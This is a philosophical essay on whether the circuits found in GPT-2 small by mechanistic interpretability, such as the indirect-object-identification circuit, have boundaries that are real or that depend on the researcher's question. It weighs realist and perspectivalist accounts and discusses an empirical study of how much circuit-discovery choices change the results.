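The realist hopes to find sets whose leakage goes up whenever anyone adds or removes a component. Imagine three heads joined by links of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with four links of 0.05 to the rest of the network. Their leakage is 0.2/2.6, or about 0.08. If we remove the head with the 0.9 and 0.7 links, and the weak links all belong to the other two, leakage jumps to 1.8/2.6, or 0.69. If we instead add an outside component that has one of the weak links to the set and 0.6 of links elsewhere, it rises to 0.75/3.2, or 0.23. The three heads form a natural unit, and a researcher who had never heard of the task they perform could find it. (The whole network has no crossing edges and so a leakage of zero, which means that any serious measure must also correct for size.)

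If the researcher measured edge strengths only on IOI prompts, the choice of phenomenon would already be part of the measurement. A thoroughgoing realist should therefore prefer general text, or even the weights alone, from which one can compute how much of one head's output another head can read. A researcher is free to ignore the resulting clusters, but the encyclopedia's entry points out that a division that cuts across dense interactions makes it hard to find simple generalisations about how the pieces work together.

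The published IOI boundary does not seem to fall where interaction is weak. It excludes the MLP blocks, yet removing the later ones makes the model favour the wrong name. A realist can reply that the researchers drew the boundary in the wrong place, but must then find a better one. Adding the MLPs doesn't guarantee this, because the enlarged circuit could still interact strongly with the rest of the network.

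Simon's reason for expecting clusters also applies poorly to training. A training algorithm adjusts all the weights together, and a half-formed circuit doesn't fall apart when training pauses. Tolerating damage doesn't require separable parts either. The backup heads in GPT-2 small make its behaviour robust but make the circuit's boundary harder to locate.

### Boundaries from functions

A realist might instead appeal to what a system is for. Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, argues that when biologists speak of a mechanism *for* something, they usually mean that doing it is the mechanism's function. On his account, a system is part of a mechanism for an activity only if that activity is one of its functions, and "function" must be defined strictly enough to exclude some activities.

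Garson gives the example of the acetylcholine receptor, a protein in muscle. These receptors are a mechanism for muscle contraction, and myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease, leads to paralysis by disrupting them. Garson concludes that there are no mechanisms for diseases, only mechanisms that diseases disrupt. Craver disagrees, because he lets a research community's interests determine a system's function. On his view, researchers who study paralysis could correctly say that the receptor has the function of causing it.

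Garson doesn't try to refute other senses of "mechanism", and he leaves open whether functions come from past selection, present contributions to fitness, or design. But he rules out the view that a function is whatever contribution a research community cares about, which makes his account attractive to a boundary realist. If a system's function is a fact about the system, then researchers discover the phenomenon rather than choose it, and relevance to the phenomenon fixes the boundary. Researchers still have to say whose function it is. For example, some tumours resist immune therapy by altering their protein expression, which serves a function for the tumour but not for the patient.

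In *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo defends a function-based account of computing systems against Dewhurst and Schweizer, who hold that whether something computes depends partly on the explanatory perspective observers take. Appealing to functions keeps computation from applying to everything. One can treat a lamp as computing the identity function, but the lamp does not have the function of computing anything. Functions also explain how a system can compute wrongly. If a word processor displays "s" when the user presses "a", it has made a mistake, which makes sense only if it was supposed to do something else. Coelho Mollo concludes that perspectival accounts either collapse into existing views that don't need perspectives or become implausible. He concedes that his own view depends on finding an adequate naturalistic theory of functions.

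For artefacts, he allows that functions may depend on what designers and users intended. He still considers them objective, since there are facts about what those people intended. The designers of GPT-2 small intended it to predict text, and the mechanism for that is the whole network. No one set out to build a part that identifies indirect objects, so this account doesn't give such a part a function. If smaller parts of the network have functions, they must have got them in some other way, most obviously through training.

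### Training as a substitute for natural selection

According to selected-effects theories, a part's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why parts of that type have persisted. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it. Selection processes other than natural selection may also confer functions in this way, and Garson mentions antibody selection and operant conditioning.

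Training has some of the right features. GPT-2 small learned by predicting the next token, and its loss *L* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. At each step, the algorithm moves the weights θ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, with step size η, the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

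A head's weights have their current values because of how their earlier values affected the model's predictions. This resembles natural selection, although there is no population of competing heads, and the training algorithm calculates how to change the weights instead of waiting for a useful chance variation. But operant conditioning also shapes a single individual, so the lack of a population doesn't seem to undermine the analogy.

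A bigger problem is that training does not single out the IOI task for reward. The loss is an average over all the text, in which sentences like the one about Mary and John are a tiny fraction, and it has no special term for indirect objects. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, and their thumping noise is a by-product. The ability to complete IOI sentences could similarly be a by-product of heads that training shaped to copy names and detect repetition in all kinds of text.

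One could investigate this with a complete record of training. Let *g*ₜ be the gradient, at step *t*, of the loss on IOI-like sentences with respect to the weights of head *h*, and let Δθₜ be the change that training made to those weights. Then

$$B_h = -\sum_t g_t \cdot \Delta\theta_t$$

approximates how much the changes to that head reduced the loss on IOI-like sentences. A high value would show that the head came to help with such sentences, but not that they were the reason for the changes. For that, one would have to work out how much of each Δθₜ came from IOI-like sentences and how much from other text. If nearly all of it came from other text, the benefit for IOI sentences was a by-product.

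The two negative name movers could be a defect relative to one function and a contribution to another. They lower the score of the name they attend to, which looks like a defect if the function is to name the indirect object. But they might reduce the loss by making the model less confident. Suppose a model chooses correctly between two names 90 per cent of the time. If it always gives its choice a probability of 0.99, its average loss is −0.9 ln 0.99 − 0.1 ln 0.01, or about 0.47. If it gives its choice 0.90, the loss is about 0.33. Training could therefore favour a head that lowers the score of the name the model prefers, though this example does not establish that GPT-2 small has such heads for that reason.

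Training therefore seems able to give functions to parts of a network, though these functions are probably broader than the IOI task. If training shaped the induction heads to continue repeated patterns in general, then the mechanism with that function includes whatever helps them do so in computer code or song lyrics, and names have no special role in it. Its boundary would be real by Garson's standard, but it would differ from the boundary of the 26-head circuit.

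### Circuits that recur across networks

Some interpretability researchers have taken a realist view without relying on any theory of function. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they presented as speculative: neural networks contain meaningful features, weights connect these features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form in different models. The third claim, known as universality, would support realism if it held, because a structure that turns up in networks that different people trained separately is less likely to be an invention of whoever found it.

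Results on small networks are mixed. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups, a task that generalises addition on a clock face. They could describe what the networks learned with a single family of circuits, but which members of the family a particular network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

Some researchers make stronger claims about larger models, but these concern coarser properties than circuit boundaries. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that universal phenomena, such as representations shared by different models, have increasingly appeared as practitioners scale up their models and converge on the same methods. However, the research they describe mostly concerns aggregate statistics of learning. Shared representations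 are evidence that networks pick up real structure in their training data, but they are little evidence of where a circuit ends, because two networks could represent names in much the same way and still use different sets of components to choose between them.

Even when a circuit recurs across models, the recurrence may come from the researchers' method rather than from the networks. For example, two researchers who both leave out the MLP blocks will find circuits without MLP blocks in every model they examine. Recurrence is better evidence for a boundary when researchers find it using methods that could easily have given different results.

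### Explanations already in the network

The most developed realist position in interpretability is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to extract. They call this the ur-explanation and define it as the idealised explanation of the model's behaviour on some distribution of inputs, in terms of the internal structures it has learned.

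On the realist view, researchers can be right or wrong about where a circuit's boundaries lie. An explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly even if the model computes them differently, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider the steps in between. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer closely match the model's own. They count an existing account of how a small network performs modular arithmetic as faithful, and say that some other published explanations match less well layer by layer.

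They also require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be "ontic", meaning that the things an explanation mentions must be real. The claim that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off a desk, is a causal explanation but not an ontic one, because there is no aether. The claim that a cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms is an ontic explanation, though not a step-by-step causal one. This requirement differs from Craver's claim that the mechanism itself explains. It restricts only which entities an explanation may include, so an explanation could meet it while leaving out half of the relevant heads.

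Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers can find ur-explanations. They adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which Hilary Putnam made famous. It holds that scientific theories' success at making new predictions would be a miracle if the theories were far from true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this argument to networks, which also predict new cases successfully, and conclude that their internal representations probably correspond to something in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations. If an explanation successfully predicts a network's activations layer by layer, and those activations are genuine representations, the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation. They also claim that ur-explanations are unique.

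The argument gives some support to the claim that a successful explanation is approximately true, but much less to the claim that it is the only one. Two explanations at different levels of detail could both predict the activations well, and it would be no miracle if both were approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe an explanation that matches the network perfectly, a complete record of its computation on a given input. They don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. If they are right, some criterion other than matching the activations must determine how much of the record to leave out.

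On that point they are closer to the perspectivalists than their talk of ur-explanations suggests. They say the best explanation depends on the concepts its audience already has and on what the audience wants to do with it. Someone who needs guarantees about a model may require more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. They also endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and extend it to include a choice of metric. They are realists about the structure that researchers are trying to describe, but they leave open which parts of it a circuit should include.

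### Where the phenomenon comes from

Nearly all of these proposals can define a boundary only for a given phenomenon. Mutual manipulability tests whether a part matters *to a given behaviour*. Causal betweenness requires an input and an output, and in a transformer it also requires a contrast, such as "John" versus "Paul". Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an ur-explanation relative to a distribution of inputs. If a researcher has to supply these things, it is hard to see how the boundary could belong to the network alone.

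Realists can reply that choosing a phenomenon doesn't create the facts about it. An engine's intake valve contributes both to how the engine runs and to the noise it makes. We choose which of these to explain, but what the valve contributes to either is an objective matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about mechanisms generally, and adds that the choice is itself open to correction, because the phenomenon has to exist and scientists often revise their account of it as they learn how the system works. On this view, GPT-2 small has a set of relevant components for every behaviour it exhibits, and it had all of them before anyone looked for them.

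This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that circuits are inventions. But it establishes only that the network fixes the boundary once someone has set the question, and a moderate perspectivalist agrees with that. A realist who wants more has to show that some behaviours have a special standing in the network, which makes their boundaries its real divisions and all others arbitrary. Function could give behaviours that standing, though training seems to give it to broader abilities than the ones researchers usually study. Near-decomposability could too, and researchers could test this by taking many behaviours that different teams defined independently, finding a circuit for each, and checking whether the circuits tend to end at the same weak links, with link strength measured on general text. If they did, the network would have divisions of its own. If each new behaviour's circuit ended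 in a different place, the realist would be left with a separate boundary for every behaviour that anyone could define.

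## The perspectivalist view: boundaries depend on the question

Perspectivalists expect each behaviour to have its own boundary. They agree with Garson that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something, but they think the person asking the question determines what that something is. The idea comes from an account of function that predates the new mechanists.

### Functions as contributions to a chosen capacity

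Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that scientists cite functions to explain how a larger system does what it does. He rejected the assumption, shared by most philosophers in the early 1970s, that a thing's function explains why the thing is there, so that animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood. He imagines a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed. Local people have used its shadow to tell the time for centuries, so it works as the pointer of a sundial, but its shadow doesn't explain why it is there.

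One of his examples is an assembly line. The line can make a product because each worker can do some simpler task and the workers do these tasks in the right order. A worker can do many other things, but the worker's function on the line is whichever ability we cite to explain what the line can make. If the line makes two products, a skill may be the worker's function with respect to one product and irrelevant to the other.

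Cummins turned this into a definition. A component *x* has the function of doing φ in a system *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of the system's capacity to do ψ, if and only if *x* can do φ in *s* and *A* adequately explains the capacity for ψ partly by citing *x*'s ability to do φ. In the IOI circuit, *s* is GPT-2 small, ψ is completing the sentence with "Mary", and *A* is Wang and colleagues' account. Relative to *A*, an S-inhibition head has the function of steering attention away from the repeated name. The same head might have another function, or none, relative to an analysis of how the model closes brackets in computer code.

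On this definition, a part can have a function without being necessary. Cummins points out that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, although his right kidney could do the job alone. If only necessary parts had functions, neither kidney would have one. Redundant attention heads can likewise have functions.

Cummins also mentions a boundary that depends on function. Glial cells, which surround and support neurons, are certainly part of the brain, but it is less clear whether they are part of the nervous system. To belong to the nervous system, a cell has to help explain capacities such as responding to stimuli and coordinating movement. Location therefore can't settle whether a glial cell belongs to the nervous system, or whether an attention head belongs to a circuit.

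### From functions to mechanisms

Craver extended this account to mechanisms in *Functions and Mechanisms*. His main example is the NMDA receptor, a protein in the membrane of nerve cells. When the signalling chemical glutamate binds to it and the cell is already active, the receptor usually lets calcium into the cell. But mutant receptors may fail to open, and healthy ones sometimes fail by chance. A textbook description of how the receptor works therefore describes what it is supposed to do, and Craver asks where this standard comes from.

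We might say that the receptor is supposed to admit calcium because this helps strengthen connections between cells. Stronger connections help the brain form maps of its surroundings, which help an animal find its way. But researchers have also linked the receptor to chronic pain, Huntington's disease and programmed cell death. Each chain of explanation has to stop somewhere, at what Craver calls a topping-off point, and he argues that it stops at whatever the scientist wants to understand. A scientist who wants to understand chronic pain may therefore treat different parts of the cell as relevant than one who wants to understand spatial memory.

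Craver doesn't think natural selection can supply the stopping point instead. We can learn from a trait's history what earlier instances of it did, but we can't conclude that present instances *ought* to do the same unless we also judge that survival or reproduction is good. Biologists also describe functions that selection cannot have favoured. They call a gene an oncogene because it contributes to cancer, and such genes presumably survived despite this.

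Philippe Huneman, who edited the volume containing Craver's chapter, raises another problem for the appeal to selection. A trait usually has several effects at once. For example, if nearly all the small dark moving things around a pond are flies, the frogs' history of survival doesn't settle whether their eyes have the function of detecting flies or small dark moving things. Biologists have several methods for separating such effects, but these can give different answers, and the facts of selection don't determine which method to use. Huneman concludes that even functions based on selection depend partly on a choice of explanatory strategy, though he allows for realism where the methods agree. This weakens the hope that training could give a network's parts definite functions, because heads that copy names and heads that copy capitalised words would often have reduced the loss on the same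 sentences.

Craver argues that physical edges don't determine a mechanism's boundaries either. Mechanisms cross membranes, their parts may move in different directions, and some reactions could take place anywhere in a cell. He concludes that "the world does not come prechunked into mechanisms".

Craver also says that this perspectivalism has limits. It is an empirical question whether a system exhibits a behaviour, whether a given part exists, and whether that part is relevant to the behaviour in the sense of mutual manipulability. In his view, therefore, only the selection from these causal facts depends on us.

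### One boundary for each question, or several

We can state the disagreement more exactly by treating a circuit as the output of a function:

$$C = f(M, p, q, g, \tau).$$

Here *M* is the network and *p* is the phenomenon, such as preferring the indirect object. The contrast case *q* is the alternative the researcher compares the behaviour with. The grain *g* is how finely she divides the network, and the tolerance τ is how much unrecovered behaviour she accepts.

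A moderate perspectivalist holds that *f* has exactly one value for each complete set of inputs. A strong perspectivalist holds that for at least some complete sets of inputs, two or more circuits are equally correct. A boundary realist thinks that *M* alone determines which circuits are genuine. The other inputs can only specify which of these circuits we are looking for, and anything else they pick out is not a genuine circuit.

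The choice of contrast case affects the result. A researcher might ask why the model answers "Mary" in the sentence where John gives a drink to Mary. One contrast replaces the second "John" with "Paul", so that no name is repeated. Heads that detect repetition behave differently in the two versions, so patching them should change the output. Another contrast replaces "Mary" with "Anna". "John" is now repeated in both versions, so patching those heads should change very little, but patching the heads that copy the remaining name should still matter. Once the researcher has chosen a contrast, the model determines which heads respond to it.

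This is why the moderate view is compatible with so much realism. On this view, a circuit's boundary is like a river basin's. If we pick a point on a river, the terrain determines which land drains through it. There is no such thing as *the* basin until someone picks a point, but surveyors can then measure it, disagree about it and be wrong. The land also drained that way before anyone picked the point. A boundary realist would have to add that some points, such as river mouths, are special because of the terrain itself, and that only their basins are real.

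The moderate view risks becoming impossible to refute, because its defenders could say that any two teams who found different circuits had asked different questions. To prevent this, they have to restrict the inputs to things that someone could want to know about. Of the seven choices that Mahale varies, the metric, the threshold and the variant of the prompts can reasonably belong to the question. The random seed belongs to the method, since nobody wants to know about a particular seed. The search objective seems to belong to the method too, unless it expresses something the researcher wants from the explanation. If circuits still differ when only parts of the method vary, and further tests can't favour one circuit over the others, that would count strongly against the moderate view.

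The two redundant pathways described earlier, *A* and *B*, illustrate the strong view most easily. If we ask for the smallest circuit that recovers 90 per cent of the behaviour, both {*A*} and {*B*} are correct. A moderate perspectivalist can reply that we should have asked for every part that can produce the behaviour, which gives {*A*, *B*}. That reply is fair in this case, but it replaces the original question, and it works only because we already know about both pathways and can see that they do the same thing. The moderate view needs a similar repair whenever a reasonable question has several answers.

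### Levels that depend on the phenomenon

Craver accepts that functions are perspectival, but he also defends the view that mechanisms really are arranged in levels, with a mechanism's parts on the level below it, their own parts on the level below that, and so on. Dewhurst and Isaac object that he can't hold both views. They dispute the claim that once we have specified a mechanism, there is a fact about which of its components belong on which level, rather than the old idea that the whole of nature forms one hierarchy, which few mechanists accept.

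The argument depends on the principle, which Craver and Bechtel defended in 2007, that causes act only between things on the same level. Things on different levels are related as part and whole, and neither causes the other to do anything. For example, when light changes the pigment in a cone cell, that change is part of the process by which the eye converts light into nerve signals, not a cause of it.

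Dewhurst and Isaac then reason as follows.

1. To describe a mechanism, scientists assign each component an input-output function. This singles out certain causal influences as its inputs and certain effects as its outputs.
2. By the principle above, things that exchange these inputs and outputs must be on the same level.
3. Once one level is in place, it constrains the others. Scientists look down by asking what enables each component to perform its function, and look up by treating a group of interacting components as a single thing.
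4. If functions depend on a perspective, another perspective may select other causal influences, and so put the components on other levels.
5. Nothing guarantees that the resulting hierarchies fit together into one. A successful model is therefore no evidence that the hierarchy it contains exists apart from the perspective.

A natural objection is that we could identify the parts before thinking about functions, since anyone can see that a grandfather clock has gears, weights and a cabinet without knowing what it is for. Dewhurst and Isaac reply that we could also divide the clock into left and right halves, or into metal and wood. We prefer the gears because we already have some idea of which differences matter.

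Their example of hierarchies that don't fit together comes from neuroscience. In synaptic firing, one neuron releases chemicals that act on another. The two neurons interact, so they are on the same level, and the firing of the synapse as a whole is on the level above. In ephaptic coupling, a group of neurons produces an electromagnetic field, which changes the firing of a single neuron. Chiang and colleagues (2019) studied slow waves of activity in tissue from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The waves spread even across a cut that the researchers had made to rule out transmission by synapses, and a computer model showed how the field could carry them.

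The field is a whole made up of what the group does, so it is one level above the neurons in the group. But it also acts on the target neuron, so the field and the target must be on the same level. Suppose the target also sends signals through a synapse to a neuron in the group. These two neurons are on the same level according to the account of synaptic firing, but the target is one level higher according to the account of ephaptic coupling.

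Dewhurst and Isaac also state the conflict formally. Let *F*ₓ be everything connected to *x* by a chain of part-whole relations, and let [*x*] be everything connected to it by a chain of causal interactions. Realism about levels then requires

$$F_x \cap [x] = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } x,$$

so nothing can be both a relative of *x* by composition and its peer by interaction. Take *x* to be the field. The neuron in the group is in *F*ₓ, because it helps to make up the field. It is also in [*x*], because the field acts on the target and the target acts on that neuron. So the requirement fails if we count both kinds of interaction at once.

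Synaptic firing and ephaptic coupling are different phenomena, so the example shows that a neuron's level depends on the phenomenon, but not that one phenomenon has two equally good hierarchies. A moderate perspectivalist could say that the neurons have definite levels relative to each phenomenon. Craver could retreat to that position, but he would have to give up his claim that all such decompositions nest inside one another. One could also reject the principle that causes never cross levels, which would allow the field to act on a neuron at a lower level.

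A transformer has a loose parallel. If we draw edges directly between heads, an S-inhibition head and the name mover that uses its output are on the same level. But we could also say that the name mover reads the residual stream, a sum that includes the S-inhibition head's output. On this description, a whole acts on the name mover, and the S-inhibition head's output is one part of that whole. The parallel is imperfect because the stream is only a sum, while Dewhurst and Isaac deny that the field is a mere aggregate. The same heads belong to the circuit on both descriptions, so a dispute about levels need not change the boundary.

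### What perspectivalists can be realists about

Dewhurst and Isaac's argument still allows a perspectivalist to be a realist about a good deal of structure. She can hold that entities and their activities exist, that causal interactions are real, and that composition obeys strict rules, for instance that if *a* is part of *b* then *b* isn't part of *a*. She must give up the rule that links causation to composition by confining causes to a single level. Dewhurst and Isaac disagree about what to do next. One accepts perspectivalism and wants to find the structure that remains, while the other would rather keep realism about mechanisms and look for a better theory of function.

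Lena Kästner's *Integrating mechanistic explanations through epistemic perspectives* (2018) proposed a fully perspectival account of mechanistic explanation, which analyses a mechanism's levels in terms of the epistemic perspectives that different researchers take. According to Dewhurst and Isaac, she considers perspectivalism "metaphysically neutral" and therefore compatible with full realism about mechanisms. She seems right if this means that adopting a perspective changes nothing in the system under study. But if realism includes the claim that a mechanism has its levels independently of any perspective, someone who thinks that perspectives determine levels has rejected part of realism. Glennan, whose earlier work came closest to boundary realism, also endorsed a perspectival view of mechanistic explanation in 2017.

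Philosophers have defended similar positions about science as a whole. In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), Ronald Giere uses colour vision as his model. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor in their eyes, and some have only two. The two groups sort objects by colour differently, and each sorting depends on both the objects and the viewers' eyes. The sortings are not invented, but no one in either group sees colours independently of a point of view. Giere thinks scientific instruments and theories are perspectival in the same way.

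In *Perspectival Realism* (2022), Michela Massimi asks how scientists can learn about one world from models that seem to conflict. Physicists have modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, which helps explain why heavy nuclei split, and as a set of shells, which helps explain why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable. Massimi regards such models as tools for exploring what is possible, and she is a realist about the phenomena that scientists come to know through several perspectives.

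These examples mostly support moderate perspectivalism when we apply them to boundaries. The two models of the nucleus answer different questions, and a person with three kinds of receptor does not have several equally correct ways of matching two colour samples under the same light. To support the strong view, we would need two models that draw the boundary differently but answer the same question equally well.

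### The missing rule for parts

The function *f* takes the grain *g* as an input but doesn't determine which grain to choose. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists in general have not said how to choose good parts. She compares four models of how a neuron releases signalling chemicals when other chemicals reach it. All four describe organised parts that change in regular ways, and they contain no false claims.

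The textbook model describes channels opening in the membrane and charged particles flowing through them. Another model replaces one of these steps with a vibration of the membrane that always occurs at that point but contributes nothing. Mechanists can reject it for confusing correlation with causation. A third model is far too detailed because it describes every atom. The fourth divides the neuron into four chunks from one end to the other. The chemicals change the state of the first chunk, which changes the state of the next, until the last chunk releases its own chemicals. This model explains almost nothing, even though each of its causal claims is correct.

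Mechanists say that a good model divides a system at its joints, into macromolecules rather than quarter-neurons. Franklin-Hall considers this a promissory note because mechanists have not given a rule that separates good parts from bad ones. Dividing by function doesn't seem to be enough, since each quarter of a neuron also contributes to the behaviour.

We can do the same to GPT-2 small by cutting its 12 layers into four blocks of three. The prompt determines the state after the first block, which determines the state after the second, and so on until the model answers "Mary". Patching in the state from another prompt between any two blocks would change the answer. Each block also responds to changes in the task, so it would pass Craver's test of mutual manipulability. This circuit is perfectly faithful because it leaves nothing out, but it explains hardly anything about how the model chooses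 the name.

A perspectivalist can say that whoever asks the question also chooses how finely to divide the network, and that someone who asked about blocks of three layers has a correct answer. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why researchers who want to understand the model should choose heads over blocks. Cummins offers part of an explanation. He thinks an analysis is more worthwhile when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind from it, so that their organisation explains a great deal. Heads attend to a name and copy it, which is much simpler than working out who received the drink. Saying that a block turns one state of the network into the next describes a quarter of the network in the same terms as the whole. But Cummins admits there is no sharp line between worthwhile and pointless analyses, so his criteria can rank two divisions without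 showing that only one is correct.

Interpretability researchers often write as if there were a single correct way to divide a network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call this the assumption of the One True Decomposition and argue that the field has not examined it. The assumption affects how researchers interpret odd results, such as a method dividing a network more or less finely depending on its settings. Someone who expects one true division will take this as a sign that the method has not yet found it, while a pluralist may see nothing wrong.

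Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms in the life sciences have many levels, that no single level is the mechanistic one, and that the most important level depends largely on what researchers want to do. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need a different decomposition from someone who wants to detect deception. They conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how closely it matches the network's one "real" structure.

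The argument counts against the idea that one division must serve every purpose, but rejecting that idea is a fairly weak form of pluralism. Someone could accept that a network has mechanisms nested inside mechanisms and still think each has a definite boundary. Examples with different purposes also don't show that several divisions can be equally good for the same purpose. The contrast between usefulness and real structure seems overdrawn too. If a decomposition lets researchers predict what happens when they change a part, this is presumably because the part really has those effects.

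### Can anything count as a mechanism?

Critics might worry that perspectivalism counts too many things as mechanisms. If a mechanism is whatever contributes to a behaviour that interests someone, then any behaviour, however silly, has a mechanism. Cummins considers a case like this, in which each part of the circulatory system makes a sound and together these produce a "circulatory noise", whose throbbing comes from the heart. Everything in this account is true, which raises the question of whether the heart has the function of making a throbbing sound.

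Cummins answers that the analysis is nearly pointless, because the sounds of the parts are the same kind of thing as the sound of the whole and combining them takes very little organisation. The same answer seems right for silly circuits. Somebody could look for the part of GPT-2 small that produces its answers to prompts with a prime number of words. There would be facts about which heads affect those answers, but little reason to care about them. A perspectivalist can admit this without weakening their view. Functional theories like Garson's and Coelho Mollo's are stricter about what counts, but they need an independent theory of function to justify the restriction.

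Perspectivalists can reject a proposed boundary for a *given* behaviour when experiments show that it is wrong, which makes the charge much less serious. For example, the 26 IOI heads account reasonably well for the model's average preference for "Mary", but Zhang and colleagues found that they fail to reproduce most of its errors. A researcher can choose to study those errors, but the 26 heads would still be insufficient to explain them.

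Interventions rule out a great many boundaries, but they have two limits. They test causal claims, so they can't rule out the division of GPT-2 small into four blocks, whose causal claims are all true. They also may leave more than one boundary. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from 144, and if experiments ruled out all but one in every 10²⁴ of these, about 30,000 sets would still remain. Many of these might differ only in heads that hardly matter, and a moderate perspectivalist could hope that a more exact question would reduce them to one. A strong perspectivalist expects that, in at least some cases, several will remain however exact the question is.

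## How far the analyst's choices change the circuit

Suppose several researchers look for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using different search methods and different samples of prompts. A boundary realist treats their circuits as imperfect estimates of a single set of edges, and so expects them to overlap heavily, and more so as the methods improve. A moderate perspectivalist expects the circuits to differ when the researchers' choices amount to asking different questions, and to agree when the question is the same. A strong perspectivalist expects that in some cases the circuits will differ even when the question is the same, and that no further test will favour one over the others.

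We therefore need to know two things about any pair of circuits. The first is how many edges they share. Researchers usually measure this by Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits of 100 edges each share 50, they contain 150 different edges between them, so their overlap is 50/150, or about 0.33.

The other question is whether the two circuits do the same thing. Sharing few edges is a problem for realism only if both circuits reproduce the behaviour well. If one reproduces it badly, a realist can dismiss that circuit as a mistake.

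It is hard to say which circuits are good, because a circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. According to Mahale's summary, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that these scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) adds that a different ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. In its tests of CircuitKIT, the toolkit it introduces, two methods each found a circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. When the rest of the network took its values from corrupted prompts, the first circuit scored 1.00 and the second 0.89. When the researchers set the rest to zero, the first scored only 0.22 and the second 1.00.

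### Thousands of searches for one circuit

Mahale varied how researchers find a circuit as well as how they grade it, again with GPT-2 small and IOI. Every option came from a published implementation. The plan had seven search objectives, seven ablations, four ways of corrupting prompts, two prompt variants and five random seeds. Two of the ablations never use corrupted prompts, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption. This gives 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches. Four metrics and three thresholds then determine how many edges to keep, which makes 1,540 × 4 × 3 = 18,480 specifications.

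One search objective crashed inside the software library every time, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these (52.3 per cent), so the results cover only the remaining 7,561. Mahale had registered the analysis in advance and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes, so that neither outcome could look like a surprise afterwards.

The 7,561 specifications produced 3,218 different circuits. Across all 28.6 million pairs of specifications, the median overlap was 4 per cent, and about 1 per cent of pairs had an overlap above 80 per cent.

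Mahale also wanted to know whether these differences would affect what someone reported about the network, for example in the technical documentation that EU law requires for some AI systems. A short program turned each circuit into a standard statement. In its main version, the statement gives the part of the network where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and its extent (sparse, moderate or distributed). If *N* specifications yield a statement and *n*<sub>c</sub> of them yield statement *c*, the share of pairs that disagree is

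$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

*F* was 0.732, which means that two randomly chosen specifications led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The maximum with nine possible statements is about 0.89. The most common statement, reached by 41.1 per cent of specifications, was that the circuit is distributed and lies mostly in early layers. The next, reached by 28.5 per cent, was that it is sparse and lies mostly in late layers. Mahale regards these two statements as contradictory.

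### Large circuits and small ones

The circuits range from 10 edges to 10,000, which explains much of the disagreement. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit cannot overlap by more than 0.1 per cent, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Mahale's counts of circuits by size imply that in about 47 per cent of pairs, the larger circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the smaller, so these pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4 per cent. A median overlap of 4 per cent is therefore close to what we would expect from the sizes alone, even if all the searches agreed about which edges matter most.

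Size also accounts for much of the apparent contradiction between early and late layers. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges received the same statement. It must be the one about early layers, because circuits that large count as distributed and no other distributed statement is common enough to include them. They make up 87 per cent of its 3,107 cases, so the most common disagreement is largely between circuits that contain at least 15 per cent of the network's edges and much smaller ones. Mahale notes that a random circuit of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 components and can yield only one statement. If the same is true of the large circuits that the searches found, we can learn little from "early layers" about where their computation happens.

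Mahale recognised the problem and repeated the comparison between circuits of equal size. The share of pairs with different statements then fell from 73.2 to 27.5 per cent. When the statement mentioned only the layers, the share was 27.1 per cent, still above the 20 per cent threshold for instability that Mahale had set in advance.

All the disagreement in this average comes from the smaller circuits. Between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs disagreed at each size tested below 5,000 edges, and none did at 5,000 or above. With Mahale's weighting of the sizes, about 45 per cent of pairs disagreed among circuits of up to 2,000 edges. Researchers usually publish small circuits, because large ones explain little, so the small ones matter most. Controlling for size weakens the headline results considerably, but serious disagreement remains about where small circuits lie.

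However, the searches found circuits that agreed with one another more often than random circuits of the same size, which Mahale drew for comparison. With size held fixed, 27.5 per cent of discovered pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3 per cent of random pairs. When all sizes were pooled, the random circuits appeared more consistent than the discovered ones, with 67.7 per cent of pairs disagreeing, but only because large random circuits all produce the same statement.

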